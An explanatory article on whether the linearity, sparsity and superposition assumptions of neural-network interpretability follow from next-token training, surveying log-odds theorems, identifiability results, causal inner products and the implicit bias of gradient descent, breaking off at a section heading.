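# Do the linearity, sparsity and superposition assumptions of interpretability follow from how networks are trained?

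## What do linearity, sparsity and superposition assume about a network?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. For one input, that list is the layer's activation, or representation. It has a fixed length d, so it is a point in d-dimensional space. Single entries often have no clear meaning, so much of the field works with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this square of the board is empty".

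The most common interpretability tools rest on three assumptions about how activations represent features. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction in activation space. Sparsity means that only a few features are active on any one input. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. These assumptions became popular because they seemed to fit trained networks. It is less settled whether they also follow from how networks are trained.

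### The training process in brief

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. From the text so far, x, the network computes a final vector e(x), the embedding. Each possible next token y has a vector of its own, u(y), the unembedding. The inner product of the two vectors is the token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

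P(y | x) = exp(e(x)·u(y)) / Σ exp(e(x)·u(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

Training raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Even without training, the log-odds between two tokens are a linear function of the last-layer embedding e(x). When the probability of "queen" is divided by that of "king", the denominators cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio equals e(x)·(u(queen) − u(king)), where u gives each token's output vector. The architecture guarantees this linearity only at the last layer.

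Networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the error changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Many settings of the weights usually fit the data equally well, and the method's tendency to reach some rather than others is called its implicit bias. The textbook case is a linear formula with 100 weights and ten data points, which infinitely many settings fit perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, ends at the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the error has no penalty for large weights. This happens because every step adds only multiples of the ten data vectors, and only one perfect fit is a sum of such multiples.

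Networks also differ in how much training changes their internal representations. In lazy training, the representation barely changes from its random initial state, and many tiny changes to the weights together fit the data. In rich training, the representation changes substantially. A derivation that held only for lazy training would explain little about learned features, since they would hardly differ from a random network's features.

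### The three assumptions in one formula

Write h for the activation, fᵢ for the strength of feature i in the input, and wᵢ for the direction that belongs to it. Then the assumptions are:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ, with at most k of the n coefficients different from zero, and n > d.

The sum is the linearity assumption. It means that if one feature changes and the rest stay fixed, the activation moves along that feature's wᵢ, whatever else the input contains. The limit k is the sparsity assumption. The inequality n > d is part of the superposition assumption. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so some of the wᵢ have to overlap.

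Writing a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions assumes almost nothing by itself. Any list of d numbers is a sum of d axis directions, each multiplied by one entry of the list, so every layer of every network satisfies the equation with n = d and the entries as "features". The claim becomes substantive when we fix the features in advance (for example, whether the text is French) or require that few of them be active at once.

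Overlap can also make the coefficients impossible to recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active and no coefficients are negative, measuring the activation along each direction and setting negative results to zero recovers the coefficients exactly. But the three directions add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activation as an input with none, and no decoder can tell them apart.

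Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, rule out such collisions by requiring that no combination of up to 2k directions be close to zero relative to the size of its coefficients. Two inputs with k active features each differ in at most 2k coefficients, so this condition prevents the two inputs from sharing an activation. They adopt the whole formula, with this condition added, as a postulate, then derive predictions from it and test them on real models. This leaves open why training would make the postulate true.

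### What probes, steering and autoencoders each need

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a named property from activations. It needs a vector bᵢ whose inner product with h is close to fᵢ. To steer a network, researchers add a multiple of wᵢ to the activation while the network runs, and expect the network to behave as if feature i were stronger.

These are different requirements, although people have often treated them as one. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the sum "linear representation" and the existence of good linear probes "linear accessibility". Steering rests on linear representation and probing on linear accessibility. Put the sum into the probe and the gap between them appears:

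bᵢ·h = fᵢ(bᵢ·wᵢ) + Σ fⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ), with the sum running over the other features j.

Everything after the plus sign is interference, which is what other active features add to the reading of feature i. Interference may make a feature hard to read with a linear probe even when the feature has a well-defined direction.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows how badly a linear probe can read a linear representation. Two yes-or-no features are each independently present with probability p, and a layer represents them linearly as a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A simple nonlinear rule takes a positive h to mean feature 1 and a negative h to mean feature 2, and fails only when both occur. At p = 0.01, this rule accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are, because half the variance of h comes from the other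 feature. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

Probes need neither sparsity nor n > d, though sparsity helps by keeping interference small. Sparse autoencoders need both, as well as linearity. An encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, which gives the coefficients. A decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The decoder therefore relies on the activation being such a sum, the penalty relies on k being small, the use of a dictionary wider than the layer relies on n > d, and the one-pass encoder relies on a nearly linear readout being enough.

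Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million directions. In all three, fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. These numbers don't establish n or k. The penalty lowers the active count whether or not the network itself is sparse. The researchers chose the figure of 34 million, and about 65% of those directions never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, so it is not a count of the network's features.

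### Three assumptions, three arguments

None of the three assumptions implies another. If a network represents ten features along ten perpendicular directions in a hundred-dimensional space, the representation is linear but has no superposition. Features of text are sparse because only a few apply to any given sentence, but a network could still encode each one nonlinearly, as a position along a curve.

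A representation can hold more features than it has dimensions (n > d) even if the features are not sparse. For example, the single number h = f₁ + 2f₂ can store two yes-or-no features. Its possible values, 0, 1, 2 and 3, identify every combination, however often the features occur together. This method needs a nonlinear readout and more precision as features are added, so relying on sparsity looks more practical.

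Superposition usually means that more recoverable features (n) than dimensions (d) lie along overlapping directions, and "directions" already presupposes that those features are linear. Shi and colleagues say the two claims are compatible but not logically independent. The inequality n > d is independent of linearity. A proof of linearity therefore does not establish superposition, and a model of superposition that starts from the sum has assumed linearity, so it cannot explain it.

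### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions, but people mean different things by it. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding many linear features does little to show that a network has no other kind, and the circular representations of weekdays and months in Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, count against the strong form.

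The weak form is enough for finding examples of worrying features inside a model, but certifying a model as safe by listing all of its features requires the strong form. Such certification also requires what Smith calls monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a meaning that people can understand in isolation. The formula does not include this assumption. A direction might hold the counter of some internal loop, which would be linear and useful to the network but would correspond to no property of the input.

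The weak form has the opposite defect, that it is almost impossible to refute. Every counterexample can turn out not to have been one of the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, make this complaint about a literature that grew from 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 to 447 in 2025, many of which invoke the hypothesis mainly to justify a linear tool. They propose that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. It must also state which of two things it asserts:

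- The feature is linearly readable: some linear map predicts it from the activations, with an average error below a stated tolerance.
- The network uses the representation: a specified change to it alters the output in the way that a change in the feature should.

Their first condition amounts to linear accessibility and does not require activations to be a sum of feature directions. This makes it easy to test, but a layer can meet the condition for many features without having the decomposition that a sparse autoencoder is trained to find.

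### Black and white, mine and yours

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on 20 million transcripts of random legal games of Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and enclosed discs change colour. The network received only lists of moves and never a board, yet its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

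Li and colleagues then tested whether its activations contained the board position. Nonlinear probes could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with error rates as low as 1.7%, while the error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation was not a simple linear one.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for a different feature. Their linear probes classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The accuracies below are the lowest and highest across the layers.

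| Probe | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Simple arithmetic explains the difference. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 stands for black to move and −1 for white, then the colour of a disc (+1 for black) is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe can add but not multiply, so it cannot read colour from a network that stores ownership and turn along separate directions. Roughly 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time, which is close to what the failed probes score.

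*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study with the same result, attributes the network's tracking of ownership to the rules of the game, since the legal moves depend only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. A spectator would naturally describe the discs as black and white, but the prediction task doesn't require those labels. This explanation came after the fact, however, and if researchers may redescribe a feature until a linear probe works, the hypothesis becomes very hard to falsify. Nanda and colleagues also recognize this problem, noting that a neuron that stores the square of a distance represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly.

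So far, the evidence shows only that probes can read the board from the network's activations. To test whether the network uses this information, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction for a chosen square to the activations, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. The network does rely on these directions, but it may not rely on them alone, because late in the game it often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes got the whole board right. Edits still worked at that stage of the game, and the researchers suspect that several mechanisms run in parallel.

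The gap between what a probe can read from a network and what the network uses can be much wider than in Othello. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Hänni and colleagues on suitable random, untrained one-layer networks. If such a network has enough neurons, a linear map can read from it whether any two given features are both present. A probe that finds such a combination in a trained network may therefore have found something that didn't come from training.

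### What a derivation would have to show

If the three assumptions have a deeper reason, it could come from the training objective, the optimiser, the architecture or the data. Good next-token prediction may be impossible, or at least harder, without linear features. The optimiser's implicit bias may favour linear or sparse solutions among many that fit equally well. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the architecture could be responsible, because matrix multiplication lets each neuron easily pick out its own subset of linear features. The structure may also come from the data, if text itself has many properties of which few apply at a time. These sources can combine, and a result that seems to be about one of them often depends on the others.

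The training objective depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not fully determine how the middle layers represent features. A middle layer could represent a feature along a curve, and as long as later layers straightened it out, the predictions and the error would be the same. Something other than the objective would have to rule out the curved version or make it unlikely.

Lee and colleagues observe that the theorems so far mostly concern the last layer, where softmax makes the algebra easy, but in experiments the clearest linear structure tends to appear in the middle of the network. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

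Theorems in this area also differ in strength. Some show that a representation with the desired properties exists, for instance that a layer can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Others show that such a representation minimises the error in some model of the task. Neither kind of theorem establishes what gradient descent does, since training may never find the representation shown to exist, and may stop short of the optimum or reach a different one that is equally good. A full derivation has to start from random weights, an objective and a dataset, and show that training produces linear, sparse or superposed features in the layer that researchers probe.

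## Does predicting the next word well force concepts to be linear?

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that a language model gives every next token exactly the probability it has in real text. We can then ask what those probabilities imply about the model's vectors, regardless of how the optimiser found them. The softmax formula makes log-odds between tokens linear in the embedding e(x), but a concept such as gender applies to many pairs of tokens, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Gender has a direction only if u(king) − u(queen) and u(man) − u(woman) point the same way. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, so a proof needs some assumption about how concepts shape text.

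### Text as a set of yes-or-no concepts

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) make such an assumption in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their model, n binary concepts, such as royal or not royal and male or female, underlie all text. The concepts form a Markov random field, a network that links some pairs of concepts. Each concept depends on the rest only through the concepts it is linked to.

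Each of the 2ⁿ combinations of concept values has its own token, so "queen" stands for royal, female and a definite value of every other concept. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probability of a next token is the probability of its combination of values given the values the context has fixed. Nothing else about the context affects it.

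This drastically simplifies language. The 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, would be enough for only 14 concepts. But the simplification ensures that every concept has pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept.

### King and queen, man and woman

The log-odds theorem of Jiang and colleagues has one main condition: in every context that leaves gender open, the model gives the same odds of male to female, whichever pair of tokens we use to measure them. Concepts that are independent of one another suggest such a condition. Say the odds are 3 to 2. A context that leaves both gender and royalty open might then give "king" a probability of 0.06, "queen" 0.04, "man" 0.30 and "woman" 0.20. Since log-odds are inner products,

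e(x)·(u(king) − u(queen)) = log(0.06/0.04) ≈ 0.41

e(x)·(u(man) − u(woman)) = log(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

e(x)·[(u(king) − u(queen)) − (u(man) − u(woman))] = 0.

The same holds for every other context that leaves gender open. The vector in square brackets is therefore perpendicular to all of those contexts' embeddings and to their span, the set of all weighted sums of them, so the two difference vectors have the same projection onto the span. The theorem states that the projections are parallel for all pairs of tokens that differ only in gender, and the argument shows that they are equal. The argument uses the softmax formula and the matching odds, and assumes nothing about layers or gradient descent.

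### What the projection hides

The theorem does not cover contexts that determine the gender of the next word. If the context establishes that the next word refers to a woman, "king" has probability zero, the log-odds are infinite and the equations above no longer hold. Jiang and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to the span of the contexts that leave gender open.

This restriction makes the theorem weaker than it may seem. Every open context has the same inner product with the shared projection, 0.41 in the example, whatever else the context contains. The projection therefore reflects only how common male words are relative to female ones. If the two are equally common, the log-odds are log 1 = 0, both projections are the zero vector, and the theorem holds trivially. Whatever separates male contexts from female ones then lies entirely in the part that the projection removes, which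 a probe or steering vector would need.

A second gap lies in the condition itself. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves gender open but fixes royalty, so in this model of text "man" and "woman" both have probability zero after it. The data therefore don't determine a ratio between them. The theorem still assumes that the trained model gives them odds of 3 to 2 here as well, which even a perfect fit to the data wouldn't guarantee. Without that assumption, the argument covers only the contexts in which all four words are possible.

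Softmax also never outputs exactly zero. A network can only approach a probability of zero as its vectors grow without limit, so finite vectors can't reach the perfect optimum. Jiang and colleagues prove further theorems about how gradient descent behaves as it moves toward that optimum.

### When concepts depend on one another

Now suppose that royal figures in text are mostly men, at 4 to 1, while other people divide evenly. With correct prediction, the vector for a context that leaves royalty and gender open has an inner product of log 4 ≈ 1.39 with u(king) − u(queen) and of zero with u(man) − u(woman). These two differences therefore can't be parallel, whatever their lengths, so correct prediction rules out an exact gender direction in this case.

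Jiang and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent concepts by considering only contexts that leave gender open but fix all of its neighbours. They show that if gender has r neighbours, the projected difference vectors lie in a subspace of at most 2^r dimensions. With no neighbours this is a single direction again, but with ten it can have 1,024 dimensions, which is a weak restriction in a layer with a few thousand. Taken literally, their condition implies that the projections coincide, which is stronger than the bound. This is because it assigns the same odds to every pair of tokens in a given context, so the subtraction above still works. But the condition again sets odds for tokens that the context has ruled out, and no amount of text could enforce those odds.

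*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact criterion that does not rely on hidden concepts. Two difference vectors are parallel, within the subspace that affects predictions, if and only if the log-odds of one pair are a constant multiple of the log-odds of the other pair in every context. Whether gender has a direction at the optimum therefore depends on the text, because the log-odds of "king" against "queen" would have to be proportional to those of "man" against "woman" everywhere. English doesn't quite meet this condition, since a passage about chess or playing cards can make "queen" much more likely than "king" for reasons unrelated to gender. So the direction is approximate at best, and how good the approximation is depends on how often the log-odds move together.

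Jiang and colleagues also trained models in simulations on concepts with random dependencies, where the simple log-odds condition generally fails. The difference vectors were still nearly parallel. The optimum of the training loss does not explain this by itself, and they attribute it to gradient descent.

### Two models with the same predictions

If two separately trained models both reach the correct probabilities, do they also have the same representations? Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that they do, up to a linear map. In the form that Marconato and colleagues restate, their theorem assumes that:

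- both models have d-dimensional embeddings and give every token the same probability in every context;
- one of them satisfies a diversity condition, meaning that its embeddings span all d dimensions and so do the differences between its unembeddings.

Then there is a single invertible matrix M with e(x) = M e′(x) for every context x, where the prime marks the second model.

The proof is short. Pick a reference token y₀ and d other tokens y₁, …, y_d for which the differences u(yⱼ) − u(y₀) are linearly independent. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so

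e(x)·(u(yⱼ) − u(y₀)) = e′(x)·(u′(yⱼ) − u′(y₀)) for j = 1, …, d.

These are d linear equations for the d entries of e(x). Solving them gives e(x) as a matrix times e′(x). The matrix is the same for every context because the tokens are the same, and it must be invertible because otherwise the vectors e(x) couldn't span all d dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider the diversity condition easy to satisfy for a model like OpenAI's GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

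An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel and turns a linear probe for one model into a linear probe for the other. If gender has a direction in one model, it therefore has a direction in both. Nonlinear structure carries over too. If one model places the days of the week on a circle, the other places them on an ellipse, and neither has a single direction for them. The theorem explains why linear properties would recur across models once they exist, but not why any particular concept would be linear.

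Marconato and colleagues also drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. The parts of the embeddings that affect predictions are still linearly related between the models, but the other parts need not be. Suppose the embeddings have three dimensions but all differences between unembeddings lie in a plane. The component of e(x) perpendicular to that plane has no effect on any probability, so it could be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text. Two difference vectors that are parallel in one model may therefore not be parallel in another model that makes identical predictions.

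In practice, researchers see parallel patterns even when they plot whole vectors along their directions of greatest variance. Large arbitrary components would hide these patterns, so in trained models it seems that little of this freedom is left or that it goes mostly unused. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold, or that the architecture or training algorithm may favour a subset of the equivalent models.

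Marconato and colleagues treat linear probes in the same framework. They consider a text s followed by a question such as "Is the text written in English?". Suppose the embedding after the question is a linear function of the embedding before it, plus a constant, at least along the directions that separate the possible answers. A linear probe on the embedding of s alone can then reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after the question. Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do. The supposition remains unproved, and they leave it to future work to show why linear properties emerge, "if they do at all".

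### From tokens to the concepts behind them

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, compare a model with the process that generated its training text, instead of with a second model. In their account, hidden concepts with finitely many values and arbitrary dependencies generate both the context and the next token. A token doesn't have to fix all the concepts. Write c for one combination of concept values. Once c is given, the context has no further bearing on the next token, so Bayes' rule yields, for every possible c,

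log P(y | x) = log P(c | x) + log P(y | c) − log P(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues average this over the combinations c, weighting each by P(c | y), its probability given the token. Then they subtract the same expression for a reference token and solve d equations for e(x), as in the proof above. The result is

e(x) = A q(x) + b − remainder,

where q(x) lists log P(c | x) for every combination c, while the matrix A and the vector b don't depend on the context. The embedding is thus roughly a linear function of the log-posteriors, the logarithms of how probable each combination is given the context.

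The quality of the approximation depends on the last term of the Bayes equation, which ends up in the remainder. Liu and colleagues conclude that the remainder disappears if the context and next token together fully determine the concepts. If they leave a little uncertainty, two more conditions have to hold. Changing the token must not change log P(c | x, y) much, and the tokens in the d equations must each imply nearly the same distribution over concepts. The second condition is almost the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues assume, since in their model each token determines all the concepts. It also shrinks the weights on the log-posteriors in those d equations, so the approximation is informative only if the remainder shrinks faster than the weights.

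Even a perfect approximation doesn't give each concept a direction, because q(x) concerns whole combinations of concepts. With 20 binary concepts it has over a million entries, which A compresses into perhaps a few thousand dimensions. Single concepts do get directions in one important case. If the context leaves the concepts independent of each other, the log-probability of a combination is a sum with one term per concept. The weights in each row of A add up to zero, because they come from differences between probability distributions. For binary concepts everything then collapses to

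e(x) = b + Σ aᵢ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the probability of concept i given the context and aᵢ is a fixed vector. This is the sum that the linearity assumption asks for, up to a constant, and the strength of each feature is the log-odds of the concept.

This no longer works if the concepts remain statistically dependent given the context. For example, a passage might establish that the speaker is either a French woman or a Spanish man. The log-probabilities of the combinations then include a term that depends on gender and language jointly, so the embedding need not split into a gender part and a language part. Liu and colleagues also derive concept directions in a limiting case where the context almost determines every concept, which leaves little dependence between them.

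### When the predictions are only nearly right

Real models never match the distribution of text exactly, and even a small mismatch can matter. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss a model incurs by using its own probabilities instead of the true ones. It gives unlikely tokens very little weight. If a model lowers a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, the token's log-odds against a common word change by about 6.9, but if one in a million was correct, the expected loss in that context rises by less than 0.00001. The proofs above solve for e(x) from such log-odds, so an error that hardly affects the loss may change the solution a lot.

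Nielsen and colleagues prove that the divergence between two models can be as small as we like while no linear map relates their embeddings. In two dimensions, their construction looks like a clock face:

1. All unembeddings have the same length and point in different directions, like hands on the clock. Each context's embedding points closest to the hand of its most likely next token.
2. A second model shuffles the tokens among the hands and moves the embeddings along with them, so that each context keeps the same angle to the right token. "King" might sit beside "queen" in one model and beside "Tuesday" in the other.
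3. The hands of both models grow longer while the embeddings stay fixed. Both models become almost certain of the same token in every context, and the divergence between them goes to zero.

Whenever there are more tokens than dimensions, there is some shuffle for which no linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. If each input in a dataset has only one correct label, both models can also get arbitrarily close to zero loss.

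Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. Language models are some way from this extreme, since many contexts have several plausible continuations and getting the odds between them wrong raises the loss. The loss therefore constrains the difference between "king" and "queen" fairly well in contexts where both are plausible, but poorly in the far more numerous contexts where neither is.

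Two models do have similar representations if their distributions are close under a different distance, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and tokens. Unlikely tokens also affect this distance. If it is at most ε, the models' representations differ by at most 2dε on a measure that ignores linear maps. Training doesn't minimise this distance, but in synthetic experiments wider networks were closer to each other under it and had more similar representations.

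### Angles that the objective leaves open

Researchers often compare concepts by the angle between their directions. The training objective doesn't determine these angles, even at the exact optimum. Suppose two concepts have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) among the unembeddings. Multiplying every unembedding by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns these directions into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. If we also multiply every embedding by the inverse transpose of that matrix, all inner products between embeddings and unembeddings stay the same, and so does every prediction.

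*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common claims by whether they remain true after such a change of coordinates. Offsets that are constant across pairs stay constant, and a property that a linear probe can read stays readable, but cosines and lengths are not preserved. If a matrix A multiplies the embeddings, it also multiplies steering vectors, while the inverse transpose of A multiplies probes. Whether a concept's probe and steering vector are "the same direction" therefore depends on the coordinates.

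Inner products between embeddings and unembeddings avoid this problem because they are log-odds. Jiang and colleagues use this to show that part of the apparent perpendicularity does follow from correct prediction. If gender and language are unconnected in the network of concepts, learning that a text is in French doesn't change the odds of male to female. The shift in e(x) when the context reveals the language must therefore have an inner product of zero with u(king) − u(queen). This result relates an embedding direction to an unembedding direction, and it holds in any coordinates.

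Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for an inner product that makes sense among the unembeddings alone. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" illustrate, but English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two separable concepts perpendicular.

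To find one, they assume that when we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any separable concept. This narrows the options but leaves d free parameters, and they pick the simplest choice:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. Using this inner product amounts to whitening, a linear change of coordinates after which the unembeddings vary equally in all directions. It also solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates. If a matrix A multiplies all unembeddings, the covariance changes to A Cov(u) Aᵀ, the A's cancel, and ⟨a, b⟩ keeps its value.

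Park and colleagues prove that several notions of linearity agree if a concept is linear, but they don't derive the linearity itself. Their definitions assume that all word pairs for a concept share a direction. Under a causal inner product, and given enough separable concepts, they show that this direction also yields the concept's probe and its steering vector. Multiplying the direction by Cov(u)⁻¹ gives a vector that, when added to e(x), raises the odds of the concept without changing those of separable concepts.

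Park and colleagues tested whether the shared directions exist in LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's average direction, calculated without the pair under test, much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French–Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not.

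The framework covers only concepts that show up in pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept with no such pairs and notes that one pair can fit several concepts.

### Random words look perpendicular too

Park and colleagues also found that most of their 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and took this as a sign that the inner product reflects meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost any directions would have passed this test. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Whitening makes directions even closer to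 perpendicular by spreading the unembeddings out evenly. If a layer had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the tokens meant.

Golechha and colleagues mostly examine a follow-up paper by Park's group, which applies the same inner product to hierarchies such as animals and mammals in Google's Gemma model. They reran its code on other word lists. Words for joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories that put "toaster" with "penguin" and "submarine" showed the same geometry as real ones, and so did a random, untrained unembedding matrix. The definition of a causal inner product permits all this because it requires separable concepts to be perpendicular but allows other concepts to be perpendicular too.

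Park and colleagues report some structure that chance wouldn't produce. Related concepts, such as the various verb forms or the four language pairs, had clearly non-zero inner products. This is partly because a shift from French to German followed by one from German to Spanish is a shift from French to Spanish, so those three directions can't all be perpendicular. Their steering results are not independent evidence. Adding the gender vector to e(x) raised LLaMA-2's odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds between "King" and "king" almost unchanged. But at the last layer, the change in log-odds is the causal inner product of the gender direction with the difference between the two words, so the experiment measures the same near-zero inner product again.

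The objection weakens the evidence that word pairs share a direction much less. Park and colleagues compared those pairs with 100,000 random ones, and because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, the word pairs are unlikely to align closely by chance. The objection does apply to near-zero inner products, which researchers still use as evidence. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats a near-zero value as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. This is informative only if the inner products of separable concepts are closer to zero than those of random vectors, which are already within a few hundredths of zero.

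## Does gradient descent make concept directions parallel?

The log-odds argument left out the contexts that determine the gender of the next word. In those contexts, training can only keep lengthening the vectors. As the vectors grow, they may come to share a direction that correct prediction alone does not require. Ordinary linear classification also has no finite solution and is easier to analyse.

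### Training that never finishes

A linear classifier has a weight vector w and classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. If we multiply every input of the negative class by −1, correct classification means that w·x is positive for all inputs. The exponential loss is the sum of exp(−w·x) over the training inputs. Once some w classifies every input correctly, doubling it lowers the loss further, so no w minimizes the loss. Gradient descent therefore increases the length of w without limit, and only the direction of w can converge.

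Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove where the direction settles. They assume that:

- some weight vector classifies every training input correctly;
- the loss is smooth, always decreasing and has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does;
- gradient descent takes steps of a fixed and sufficiently small size.

From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

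w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training input. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so w ends up pointing along ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest inputs.

The result holds because an input's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as w·x grows. When w is long, an input with w·x = 20 contributes about 22,000 times less than an equally long input with w·x = 10. Nearly all of the gradient therefore comes from the inputs closest to the boundary, and w becomes a positive combination of them. If these inputs are all equally close to the boundary, such a combination satisfies the conditions that define ŵ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the maximum margin plays the same role here as the smallest sum of squared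 weights does in linear regression.

The direction converges very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls like 1/log t, so halving the error reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total. The result also depends on the loss and the optimiser. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee et al., 2018) extends it to linear networks of any depth but shows that it fails for losses with sufficiently heavy tails. Soudry and colleagues stress that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, a common choice for language models, have a different bias.

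### One classification problem for every pair of words

Jiang and colleagues found the same kind of problem inside next-token prediction. In their model of text, binary concepts determine the next token. Take one context that reveals only that the next word is female, with embedding a, and another that reveals only that it is male, with embedding b. Let v = u(queen) − u(king). The odds of "king" against "queen" are exp(−a·v) in the first context, and the odds of "queen" against "king" are exp(b·v) in the second. Both should be zero, so training has to reduce

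exp(−a·v) + exp(b·v).

This is the exponential loss of a classifier v with two training inputs, a and −b. The difference v′ = u(woman) − u(man) has the same loss, with the same a and b. If the embeddings stay fixed while gradient descent trains the unembeddings, all pairs that differ only in gender give the same two-point problem. Their difference vectors converge to its maximum-margin direction, so the cosine between any two of them approaches 1. This is Theorem 4 of Jiang and colleagues, which requires no condition on log-odds and no projection.

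For example, let a = (1, 1) and b = (−1, 1), so that the two training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The shortest vector whose inner product with both inputs is at least 1 is (1, 0). If v starts out pointing too far up, it has a smaller inner product with (1, −1), so that input gets more weight in the gradient and turns v back toward the horizontal.

In a space with more dimensions, v may also start with a component perpendicular to both a and b. Training never changes that component, because each step adds only multiples of a and b. It becomes a smaller share of v only because the rest of v grows. Suppose that after t steps the shared part of two difference vectors has length log t, and their leftover components have length 5 and are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the vectors is then about 0.66 after a thousand steps and 0.88 after a million.

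The theorem requires the two embeddings to be different. They must also point in different directions, because otherwise no v could have a positive inner product with one and a negative inner product with the other. Random high-dimensional vectors practically always meet this condition.

### Training both sides at once

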